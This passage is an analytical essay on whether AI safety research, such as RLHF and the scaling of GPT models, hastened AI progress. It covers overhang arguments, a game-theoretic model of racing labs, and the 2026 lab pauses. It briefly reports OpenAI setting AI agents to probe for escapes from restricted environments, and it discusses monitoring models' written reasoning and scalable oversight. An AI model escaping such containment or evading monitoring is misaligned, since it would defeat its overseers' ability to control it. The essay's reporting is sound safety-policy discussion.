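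Ngo remembers the argument that WebGPT would make models more honest as coming from John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist who worked on the project. Someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team also remembers this justification, and recalls arguing with the people involved that it was "obviously not a good theory of impact". Ngo doesn't remember whether the ChatGPT team justified the launch on safety grounds. But there is strong evidence that alignment research contributed to ChatGPT, which drew on both InstructGPT and WebGPT.

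### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly for other reasons. It talked directly to the public, anyone could easily try it, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. So he thinks supervised learning, in which the model just imitates good dialogues, would have done nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This overstates RLHF's role, since ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model and a convenient chat window. His better argument was that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said about controversial subjects. Christiano answered that supervised examples seem to give finer control, though he agreed that training on them works less well.

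Ngo's main evidence is OpenAI's report that its labelers preferred the small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thinks the comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please labelers. Ngo at first said this didn't change his point much. When a reader asked why not, he conceded that correcting for this bias could plausibly bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

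The comparison has another weakness. Christiano was comparing RLHF with supervised learning, so the result counts against him only if the larger model had already had supervised training. Ngo added a bracket to OpenAI's sentence saying that it had, but the original sentence mentions only "a 175B GPT-3 model". If that was ordinary GPT-3, the labelers were comparing a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions with one it hadn't, and RLHF may deserve only part of the credit.

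Comparing two other OpenAI models comes closer to a fair test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate written demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano said he had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. However, OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two. Some people would also call text-davinci-002's training a kind of RLHF, since it learned from outputs that people had rated.

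Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which gave some fairly unhinged answers when it appeared in early 2023. Based on Gwern's guesses, he thought Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. If Gwern was right, Sydney is good evidence for Habryka's view, though it may show only that Microsoft launched too early. A commenter countered that Character.AI's chatbots had impressed people, apparently with little more than prompting and training on role-play dialogue, but wasn't sure that the company had done without RLHF.

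RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and easier to control. But none of this evidence shows that the public would have ignored a version without it.

### How much time the launch cost

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this was implausibly high until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with a broad count of AI investment, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to 2–5% of that total.

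They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AGI. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would have three to five times the effect of most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. On Christiano's figures, that would be roughly three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Christiano estimated that the launch, including its other effects, had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

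Christiano guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He added them to his post long after publishing it, but he and Habryka had discussed ChatGPT's launch within months of it, before most of the investment that followed. Looking back from 2026, Ngo calls the launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He doesn't estimate how many weeks or years sooner it made AI progress happen, and we can't work that out from the later investment, because some of it would have come anyway when the next good model appeared.

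Christiano also argued that Schulman's team would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good" without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stopped if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He added that the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind did build an RLHF chatbot in 2022, but Irving led the work.

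Anthropic's early research fits the same pattern. In its first paper, Anthropic described training a "helpful, honest, and harmless" language assistant and said that general-purpose, highly capable AI now made it possible to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing the assistant so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. By his account, safety researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that labs developed in 2022.

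Citing Schulman is therefore a reasonable reply to someone who blames Christiano alone, but a poor one to someone who blames safety researchers as a group. The group's defenders need to show that people with no interest in safety would soon have built an equally good chatbot. Character.AI suggests that they might have. Overall, the evidence that alignment research helped produce ChatGPT is strong, the evidence that it made ChatGPT much more successful is moderate, and the estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will come as a result are guesses.

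### Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3

The second chain starts with GPT-1, which was mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project and had nothing to do with alignment. Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. According to Ngo, Amodei justified this in significant part by saying it would help alignment research. Amodei gave this reason at the time, telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving gave Sebastian Mallaby a similar account of the early attempts to make language models follow instructions. He said the researchers struggled for a while and then thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

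This reasoning was sensible up to a point, since researchers can't test whether a model would obey a request it doesn't understand. But it gives them no way to decide when a model is strong enough, because a stronger one will always allow them to study something new.

Safety researchers did not all support aggressive scaling. Mallaby names Christiano among those who did, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed it inside OpenAI. Ngo instead criticises him for saying nothing critical in public while he worked there, because outsiders then took his reputation as support for OpenAI's strategy.

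Ngo thinks the 2020 scaling laws paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even a paper this likely to speed up AI. Readers then told him that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing them. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as the team's leader and the paper's senior author. He retracted the claim, though he still found it odd that a team leader would oppose a paper and see it published anyway. The paper may have sped up AI whatever Amodei wanted, but the episode shows that Ngo's method of inferring motives from actions can easily go wrong.

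Amodei had other reasons to scale. He had argued internally around 2018 that more computing power would lead to AGI, and Ngo understands that he wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. If these reasons alone would have led him to scale, then Amodei cared about safety and sped up AI, but his concern for safety didn't cause the speed-up. And if he had refused, someone else at OpenAI or Google might have built the larger models. Hao writes that only OpenAI could have produced these models, but Ngo disagrees because computing power was steadily getting cheaper.

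There is strong evidence that safety-minded people led the scaling, moderate evidence that safety was one of their real reasons, and weaker evidence on whether they would have stopped without that reason. Neither InstructGPT nor ChatGPT would have been much use if built on a weak model, so this path from safety concerns to scaling may have mattered more than RLHF did.

### Irving's move to DeepMind

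DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Ngo, who was there, remembers that the few colleagues who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need some kind of body, even a virtual one. One team was building a huge game world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another and perhaps become intelligent the way animals had. The language work he knew of took place in similar game worlds. Demis Hassabis doubted that a system could learn much from words without experiencing what they referred to.

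Irving came from OpenAI with the opposite view. He argued that people have put what they learned from that experience into language, so a model can pick it up from text. He knew that OpenAI had already developed models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research.

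Hassabis later said that he hadn't expected Sparrow's training to work, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is also evidence against Christiano's view, and it comes from someone who had wanted a different approach to succeed. Ngo thinks Sparrow was important for the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

Some people at DeepMind argued that speeding up the development of language models would make the world safer, because they were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by pursuing rewards. Ngo allows that this argument might have been a good one at the time, but he doubts that the people making it were sincere. He says that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF. That doesn't follow, because a researcher could think it dangerous to train an agent from scratch to maximise a score, but much less dangerous to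 use a little reinforcement learning on a model that has already learned from human writing.

There is good evidence that Irving changed DeepMind's direction, because Ngo's memory of the lab before Irving arrived fits Mallaby's account of what happened afterwards. It is harder to say how much time he saved DeepMind. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, which might have persuaded DeepMind to build language models anyway. But if Ellen is right that Google's executives wouldn't invest much more in them until ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind without Irving might have had little to build on by then.

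Irving has been franker about this than most. Ngo quotes a post in which Irving explained why he later joined Britain's AI Security Institute. In it, Irving acknowledged that safety researchers at the labs speed up AI as well as make it safer. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Whether faster progress now prevents a jump later

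Even if all three chains sped up AI, their defenders can argue that this made the world safer by reducing an overhang, the gap between what companies spend on training and what they could spend. Suppose the most expensive training run costs $1 billion, but companies could afford $100 billion. If something convinces them to spend that much, they can multiply their spending by 100, and AI might suddenly become far more capable. If they are already spending $10 billion, they can multiply it only by ten, so the jump would probably be smaller.

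Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then rushed to catch up. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so slowing down at that stage would be worth more than slowing down in 2018. He thought this cancelled most of the benefit of delaying AI by avoiding RLHF.

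Ngo objects that people build on earlier progress, so more progress now usually means more later. The overhang argument works only if something else will hold AI back. In his experience, people who wanted to speed up one thing simply assumed that another would remain scarce. But safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public awareness and even visas for AI researchers, which leaves little that could hold AI back. Ngo also remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

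A reader defended the argument by pointing out that it implied powerful AI would arrive sooner, not later. Because the world would have fewer chips at that point, the AI would improve more slowly once it became dangerous, giving governments and researchers more time to deal with each stage. Ngo had said that the argument fails if AI can improve itself rapidly through better software alone, as some safety researchers now think it might. The reader replied that such an AI would still need chips to run on and would improve more slowly with fewer of them.

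That seems logically right, but it assumes that the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever happens to AI. The reader admitted that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument by attracting investment in hardware, and ChatGPT was an extremely impressive demonstration. Another commenter thought that AI would now probably start to improve itself just as hardware investment was growing fastest, so people who tried to use up the overhang had picked almost the worst possible time. The overhang argument is a poor defence of ChatGPT, though it might still justify quiet research that attracted no investors.

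### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ngo's history covers a few famous projects, which he may have chosen because they fit his argument. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, looked more broadly, comparing models' scores on many safety benchmarks (standard tests) with their general capability. One of its authors said in the discussion of *What just happened?* that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability, including those for alignment with human preferences, which RLHF is meant to improve.

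A high correlation means that a developer could get a better safety score just by building a more capable model. It doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable. If a benchmark measures accuracy, a more capable model will do better on it even if nobody has worked on safety. The paper therefore supports Ngo's complaint that people can present capabilities work as alignment, but not his account of what caused ChatGPT.

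It also counts against his broader conclusion that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. The other half of the benchmarks correlated less with capability, so researchers could still use them to look for progress in safety that didn't come from building stronger models. The paper recommended that people who publish a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, instead of relying on an argument that it is relevant. One commenter thought labs could do this with little extra work while testing a new model before release. Another asked for results from 2025 and 2026 models, which would be more useful now because models have changed so much that the old correlations may no longer hold.

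### What the research gave in return

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't easily check), thought Ngo's history bore on his own work. He saw that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and said that if they had made things worse, he ought to change his own approach. But he thought Ngo had counted the harm and assumed there was hardly any benefit. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures to do what users want, so almost any progress on alignment will help to sell AI. Marks didn't think that showing the research had helped to sell AI settled whether it was worthwhile. He did agree with Ngo about overhangs, calling those arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

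Christiano intended RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Ngo says, roughly, that the next step never happened, and that Anthropic instead had AI do more and more of the judging. Marks still thinks it was right to begin with the simple method, because if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or the model had just benefited from human feedback.

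Marks also listed ways in which today's AI is better than it might have been. Models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. They are of some use for work that has no easily checked answer, including investigations of how AI behaves. He thinks all this is probably due in large part to developers building AI from language models. If so, the people who advanced language models may have sped up AI development and also made AI safer, and a critic who blames them for the speed must also credit them for the added safety.

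Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He also said that weighing the benefits would require comparing what happened with imaginary histories, which nobody can do reliably. That is a fair reason to distrust researchers who are sure their work did more good than harm, and an equally good reason not to be sure that they achieved the opposite of what they intended.

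A reader told Ngo that Yudkowsky, who has long been much more pessimistic than Christiano, had praised OpenAI's early RLHF research. The praise turned out to be for a later paper, on training models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could go. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

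## Telling a broken promise from an ideal that defeats itself

RLHF may have been a reasonable bet, but safety-minded people made similar bets at three labs, and the labs are now racing one another. Some of those people may have chosen badly, or they may have shared an ideal that leads any careful people who hold it into a race. The criticism is immanent in the strict sense only if the ideal undermines itself, because otherwise people could keep the ideal and follow it better.

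### What would violate the ideal

The best candidate for an ideal that defeats itself is "careful people should lead the development of dangerous AI". If it does defeat itself, people who follow it end up violating it, either because they let someone careless take the lead or because they take the lead and stop being careful.

Faster progress doesn't in itself violate this ideal. A lab that brought powerful AI five years nearer and stayed careful throughout would have followed the ideal fully, though it would have ignored Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies down. So the critic has to show not only that alignment research sped up AI, but also that the speed made the leaders less careful or put careless people in the lead.

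The critic doesn't have to show that this happens every time. In one of Fraser's examples, which comes from Jaeggi, a society promises people a secure place through paid work, but its labour market tends to leave some people without work. The criticism would still hold if most people had jobs. Similarly, one lab that stayed careful would not refute the critic.

Jaeggi also requires the norm to be essential to the practice, which narrows the charge. Pause campaigners reject this ideal, so it can't be essential to the whole AI safety movement. It is much closer to essential for a lab that gives safety as a main reason for its existence. If the lab's founders thought others would lead just as carefully, safety would give them little reason to start it.

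### From fear of a careless leader to weaker safeguards

The proposed mechanism begins when careful people fear whoever is ahead and start their own lab. OpenAI's founders did this partly because of Google, and Anthropic's because of OpenAI. Good evidence supports this step, though the founders probably had other motives too.

The new lab then needs capital. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, more than 650 times as much as in its first funding round. Investors who put in that much expect revenue, so the lab has to sell products that can compete with the best.

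Rivals respond by trying to build something better. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, attribute leaps in the technology partly to this competition. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that Amodei's early racing for OpenAI did a lot to create the problem he now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic. If Ngo is right, careful people helped build up the company they later felt they had to compete with.

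henryaj suspects that something similar happened with China. By his account, Americans scaled up language models to stay ahead, and a Chinese lab has since released an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's for a fraction of the price. He thinks the Americans may simply have set off a race. But he doesn't show that Chinese developers would otherwise have waited.

The argument depends on its last step, that competition weakens safeguards, which has the least evidence. The critic can cite Anthropic's policy, which no longer commits the company to delay when a careless rival is close. That policy lets Anthropic go ahead without adequate safeguards, but it doesn't show that the company has done so. Anthropic has added safeguards since 2023, but its models have also become far more dangerous, so the critic has to ask whether the safeguards kept pace. Amodei implied in September 2026 that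 they might not, writing that progress must slow "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could lead AI developers to take fewer precautions. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

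The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9 and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

In the model, how much safety a team chooses depends on its enmity, *e*, which is how much it minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

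Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all with safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

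The table shows the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When a third team joins a race between two, the risk goes up in every column, which weighs against starting one more careful lab. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 10 and enmity still at 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams but only about 0.5% with five.

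Knowing rivals' capability makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. If every team knows everyone's capability and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level only as high as its lead, so a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. Public rankings of models might therefore do harm by showing labs how close they are. Inspectors who reported only on a lab's precautions would give its rivals information about safety rather than capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other.

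Trust greatly reduces risk in the model. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for three fully informed teams drops from 53% to 32%. This fits Zarkesh's complaint that people at Anthropic had a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI.

The model doesn't fully capture the ideal, though. A founder who would be delighted to see a rival build AI safely has no enmity, and if every team felt that way, none would cut corners. But she might still cut them if she thought her rival was careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that her lab's AI would be 90% likely to be safe and her rival's 40%, and that she has a 30% chance of winning. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. If she cuts corners, and this lowers her AI's chance of being safe to 80% but raises her chance of winning to 50%, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 60%. But if her rival then cuts corners too, and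 this lowers his AI's chance of being safe to 30% and puts her chance of winning back to 30%, the chance of a safe outcome falls to 45%, which is worse for everyone than the original 55%.

Her ideal defeated itself here, but only because her rival responded and nothing stopped either of them. The teams in the model can't agree to stop, and no government can make them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could merge, build trust or agree on limits. So the model is better evidence that careful people can get stuck in a dangerous race than that they can't escape it.

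### Why restraint earns so little

A reply to Ngo from a member of ACS, a research group that studies agents made up of other agents, suggests another way the ideal could defeat itself. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how to get more out of language models, for instance by giving them space to work things out as people do on paper. These seemed like easy ways to advance capabilities, so ACS didn't write them up and continued its theoretical work. It then struggled to keep staff and find funding. The member concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and thought ACS might have grown and made its members richer and more famous if it had pursued the ideas.

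Attention works in a similar way. Ngo had praised Kokotajlo's integrity, but people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone who foresaw the trouble and never joined could not have drawn attention by resigning. The ACS member thought people listened to Ngo partly for the same reason.

The critic's best argument that the ideal undermines itself is that trying to put careful people in charge tends to select the wrong ones. If the AI safety movement gives money, jobs and attention mainly to people who build things, the careful people who end up in the lead will be those least inclined to hold back.

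The argument relies on one group's own account, which flatters the group by attributing its shortage of money to being too responsible. We also can't tell whether the group's unpublished ideas would have sped anything up. Funders could try to correct the problem by paying for restraint, but they would struggle to distinguish a group that had kept a breakthrough secret from one that never had one.

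Another commenter said he could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities, but he cared much more about not dying. The ACS member replied that most people can't keep making such sacrifices. Their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and they seldom decide to endanger everyone for money. The ACS member therefore wanted to change the incentives rather than depend on self-sacrifice. Ngo was more hopeful about individuals because he thought a few leaders who resisted these pressures would make resisting easier for others.

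### People who held back

Some people did hold back work that they worried would advance capabilities. Ngo credits MIRI with keeping its research private by default for this reason. He also mentions Janus, a researcher who knew, more than a year before the technique became mainstream, that prompting a language model to reason in steps improved its answers. As he understands it, she did not publicise it widely because she had the same worry. MIRI and Janus show that careful people can stay out of a race, but they weren't trying to run a leading AI company, which is harder to do carefully.

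Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude is a better test, because the company did want to be at the frontier. It gave up a head start by waiting, although henryaj notes that a private preview existed before ChatGPT. Anthropic still became one of the leaders, so the delay did not ruin it. But the delay didn't prevent a race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

Ngo thinks Anthropic missed an easy chance to make its restraint last. If Amodei had said publicly that he intended not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. Ngo complains that no employee had publicly resigned over that change. If Amodei did have that intention, he could have announced it in a paragraph, so not doing so looks like an ordinary, avoidable failure.

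### The calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, without yet asking anyone to slow down. John Schulman, who had worked on WebGPT, added that he would like the labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved. The letter supports the critic's view that the labs feel trapped, but its signatories evidently thought that the right tools could free them.

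Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI had had a serious security incident that he thought could have happened elsewhere. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that he favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. At each checkpoint, a developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before taking it further. He also thought that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate. Antitrust law is an obstacle from outside the ideal, and legislators could remove it.

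Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan point out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down whenever they liked. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump were obstacles to slowing down together.

Later that month, OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models after a security incident, for 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It restarted on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had blocked internet access, set AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. It had decided for itself when training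 was safe enough to resume. That week METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, described further vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Anthropic's pause is longer and, as of early December, has not ended. On 30 November the company announced that it had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying no security incident had caused the delay. UA.News reports that smaller experiments are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety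 and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

One of the experiments suggests how much competition limits what a lab will do alone. After training a new model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on the next model's capabilities. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He may have other reasons to start with a short trial, but a lab that waited three months alone would risk falling behind rivals that didn't.

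On 30 November, other labs also called for limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and that Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, governments had passed no new laws to slow the race. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", since large labs can afford to follow rules that small companies can't. Amodei's proposal to exempt smaller companies partly answers this objection, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier might still struggle with the cost.

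The two pauses show that a leading lab can stop some of its most important work for days or weeks without collapsing, but they were too short to show whether one could stop for a year. Both companies accepted some commercial cost. OpenAI also put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, whereas Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after raising $81.3 billion. If labs can afford to be careful only after raising enough money, the need for capital still shapes how careful they are.

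### How to tell the two kinds of failure apart

A contingent failure should disappear if people keep the ideal and change something else, such as a lab's leaders or its legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders and legal structures, yet both ended up racing, which suggests a deeper problem. But they are hardly independent tests, because they share a market and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

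The critic should also look at companies that never adopted the ideal. If they drop safeguards as readily under pressure, competition explains the failure and the ideal was just too weak to prevent it. To blame the ideal, she has to show that it added something, such as an extra competitor or more distrust. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that the ideal added competitors. There is less evidence that it added distrust, and most of that evidence comes from former employees such as Zarkesh.

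Finally, she can ask whether the failure would persist if everyone had to be careful. A law that bound every frontier developer would remove most of a careful lab's reason to cut corners. It would also make the original ideal less important, because it would matter less who led if even careless developers had to take precautions. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, but he now wants the law to control the pace.

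The evidence so far supports a limited version of the immanent critique. The ideal tends to defeat itself when several groups each believe they are the careful ones and nothing binds them all. Nobody has shown that it must defeat itself in every setting, as the critic of meritocracy claimed that rewarding talent does. Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves, a change that wouldn't need a law. A founder who did this would have to ask what would happen if every group that trusted its own caution started a lab.

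Anthropic's decision in January may provide better evidence if the company still considers its safeguards inadequate then. Extending the delay while OpenAI trains a stronger model would show that a leading lab can put caution before its lead. Starting training because OpenAI is getting ahead would give the critic her first clear example of the last step.

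## Deciding what a proven contradiction shows

Suppose Anthropic starts training with safeguards it considers inadequate because OpenAI is getting ahead, and the critic can show that the wish to keep careful people in the lead brought it to that point. People might conclude from this contradiction that the lab has to change, that its leaders have lost the right to blame anyone else, that the leaders' warnings about AI were false, or that the leaders should have less power. None of these conclusions follows from the contradiction alone.

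### Whether the lab has to change

Stahl thinks anyone committed to a standard has at least some reason to follow it, other things being equal. If he is right, a lab that commits itself to caution has a reason to be careful, and the critic can appeal to that reason without defending her own moral theory.

Fraser objects that some communities are committed to punishing women who have sex before marriage, and she doesn't think this commitment gives them any reason to punish anyone. Stahl answers that the reason exists in such cases, but moral reasons outweigh it. Fraser replies that the critique then depends mostly on moral reasons, which immanent critics had hoped to do without.

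She also denies that commitment provides even a weak reason. She imagines adopting, for no reason, a rule never to wear matching socks. One morning she puts on a matching pair without thinking, and when she notices, she has no reason to take them off. She does have a reason not to endorse the rule while breaking it, but she can avoid doing so by dropping the rule.

The gap in the argument is easier to see in symbols. Let *E* mean that she endorses the rule, *K* that she keeps it, and O that something ought to be so. Consistency requires O(not both *E* and not-*K*). She does endorse the rule, but to derive O(*K*) she would also need O(*E*), and the fact that she endorses a rule doesn't show that she ought to. If it did, she could justify any rule by endorsing it. For example, if she endorsed a rule to wear odd socks, she could argue that she has a reason to wear them, that she would be less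 likely to do so if she gave up the rule, and that she should therefore keep it.

A lab can become consistent by following its rule about safeguards or by withdrawing it, as Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause. A critic who objected only to the inconsistency would have to be equally satisfied with either.

The comparison with socks isn't perfect. A lab's safety policy, unlike Fraser's socks, may have led some people to take a job, and the lab owes them at least a warning before it drops the policy. The AI safety movement also had reasons for wanting caution, chiefly that advanced AI might kill everyone. Fraser expects the more general reply that communities usually have some reason for their norms. She answers that the critic must then show that those reasons are good, which the critic had hoped to avoid.

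### Norms that come with the practice

An immanent critic might say that some norms, unlike the sock rule, are not optional, because they are part of what people are doing. Someone building a house can't sensibly ask why she should care whether it will keep out the rain. Perhaps caution is to a safety-branded lab, one that gives safety as a main reason for its existence, what shelter is to a house.

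Fraser's reply draws on the philosopher David Enoch, who points out that someone who buys a toaster to use as a paperweight needn't care how well it toasts. Fraser adds the example of shmess, a game like chess except that each player tries to get checkmated. If you are playing chess but have no reason to prefer it to shmess, you do nothing wrong by trying to lose. Similarly, a safety-branded lab that stops being careful is a bad safety-branded lab, but its directors can say that they would now rather run an ordinary AI company. The critic then has to explain why they shouldn't.

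Jaeggi points out that we can't leave many social roles the way we can leave a game. Fraser answers with the Handmaids in Margaret Atwood's novel, whose role requires them to submit to sex with their masters. A Handmaid may be unable to leave her role, but she does no wrong by resisting it. Lab directors can leave their roles much more easily, so Jaeggi's point would help a critic of AI companies even less.

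Friendship may be a harder case for Fraser, because part of being a friend is that you ought to take part in friendship. But if people ought to have friends, she says, that is also true of people who have none, so the norm's authority doesn't come from the practice. She also doesn't think it helps to give up general principles and judge only that this particular launch was reckless, because the critic would still need to say why anyone should accept that judgement.

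Fraser still allows a more modest critique, in which critics look for norms that defeat themselves but don't claim that the contradiction gives their conclusions authority. She prefers this to a critique that only evaluates, because knowing that an assassin is a bad shot doesn't tell us whether the assassin ought to take shooting lessons.

In his reply to Fraser, O'Connor tries to keep more of the traditional ambition by grounding the critic's norms in the practical interests of people within the system. This works better for AI than for many of the tradition's targets, because investors and campaigners both want to stay alive. But people in every society want that, so if the critic relies on it, her standard depends little on what is special about AI labs and starts to look like the external standard she was trying to avoid.

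### Defending caution itself

A critic who wants labs to keep the ideal of caution and live up to it therefore has to argue that caution is worth its drawbacks. The simplest argument starts from the number of people at risk. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone could think the movement's leaders were far too gloomy in putting the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25% and still want strong precautions, without needing any view about trillions of future people.

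Her opponent can dispute the 1%, or argue that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would soon lead to medicines that save 5 million people a year. If a year's delay cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, more than the 5 million lost by waiting. If it cut the risk only to 0.95%, it would save 4 million, fewer than the delay would lose. Showing that a lab has contradicted itself doesn't settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

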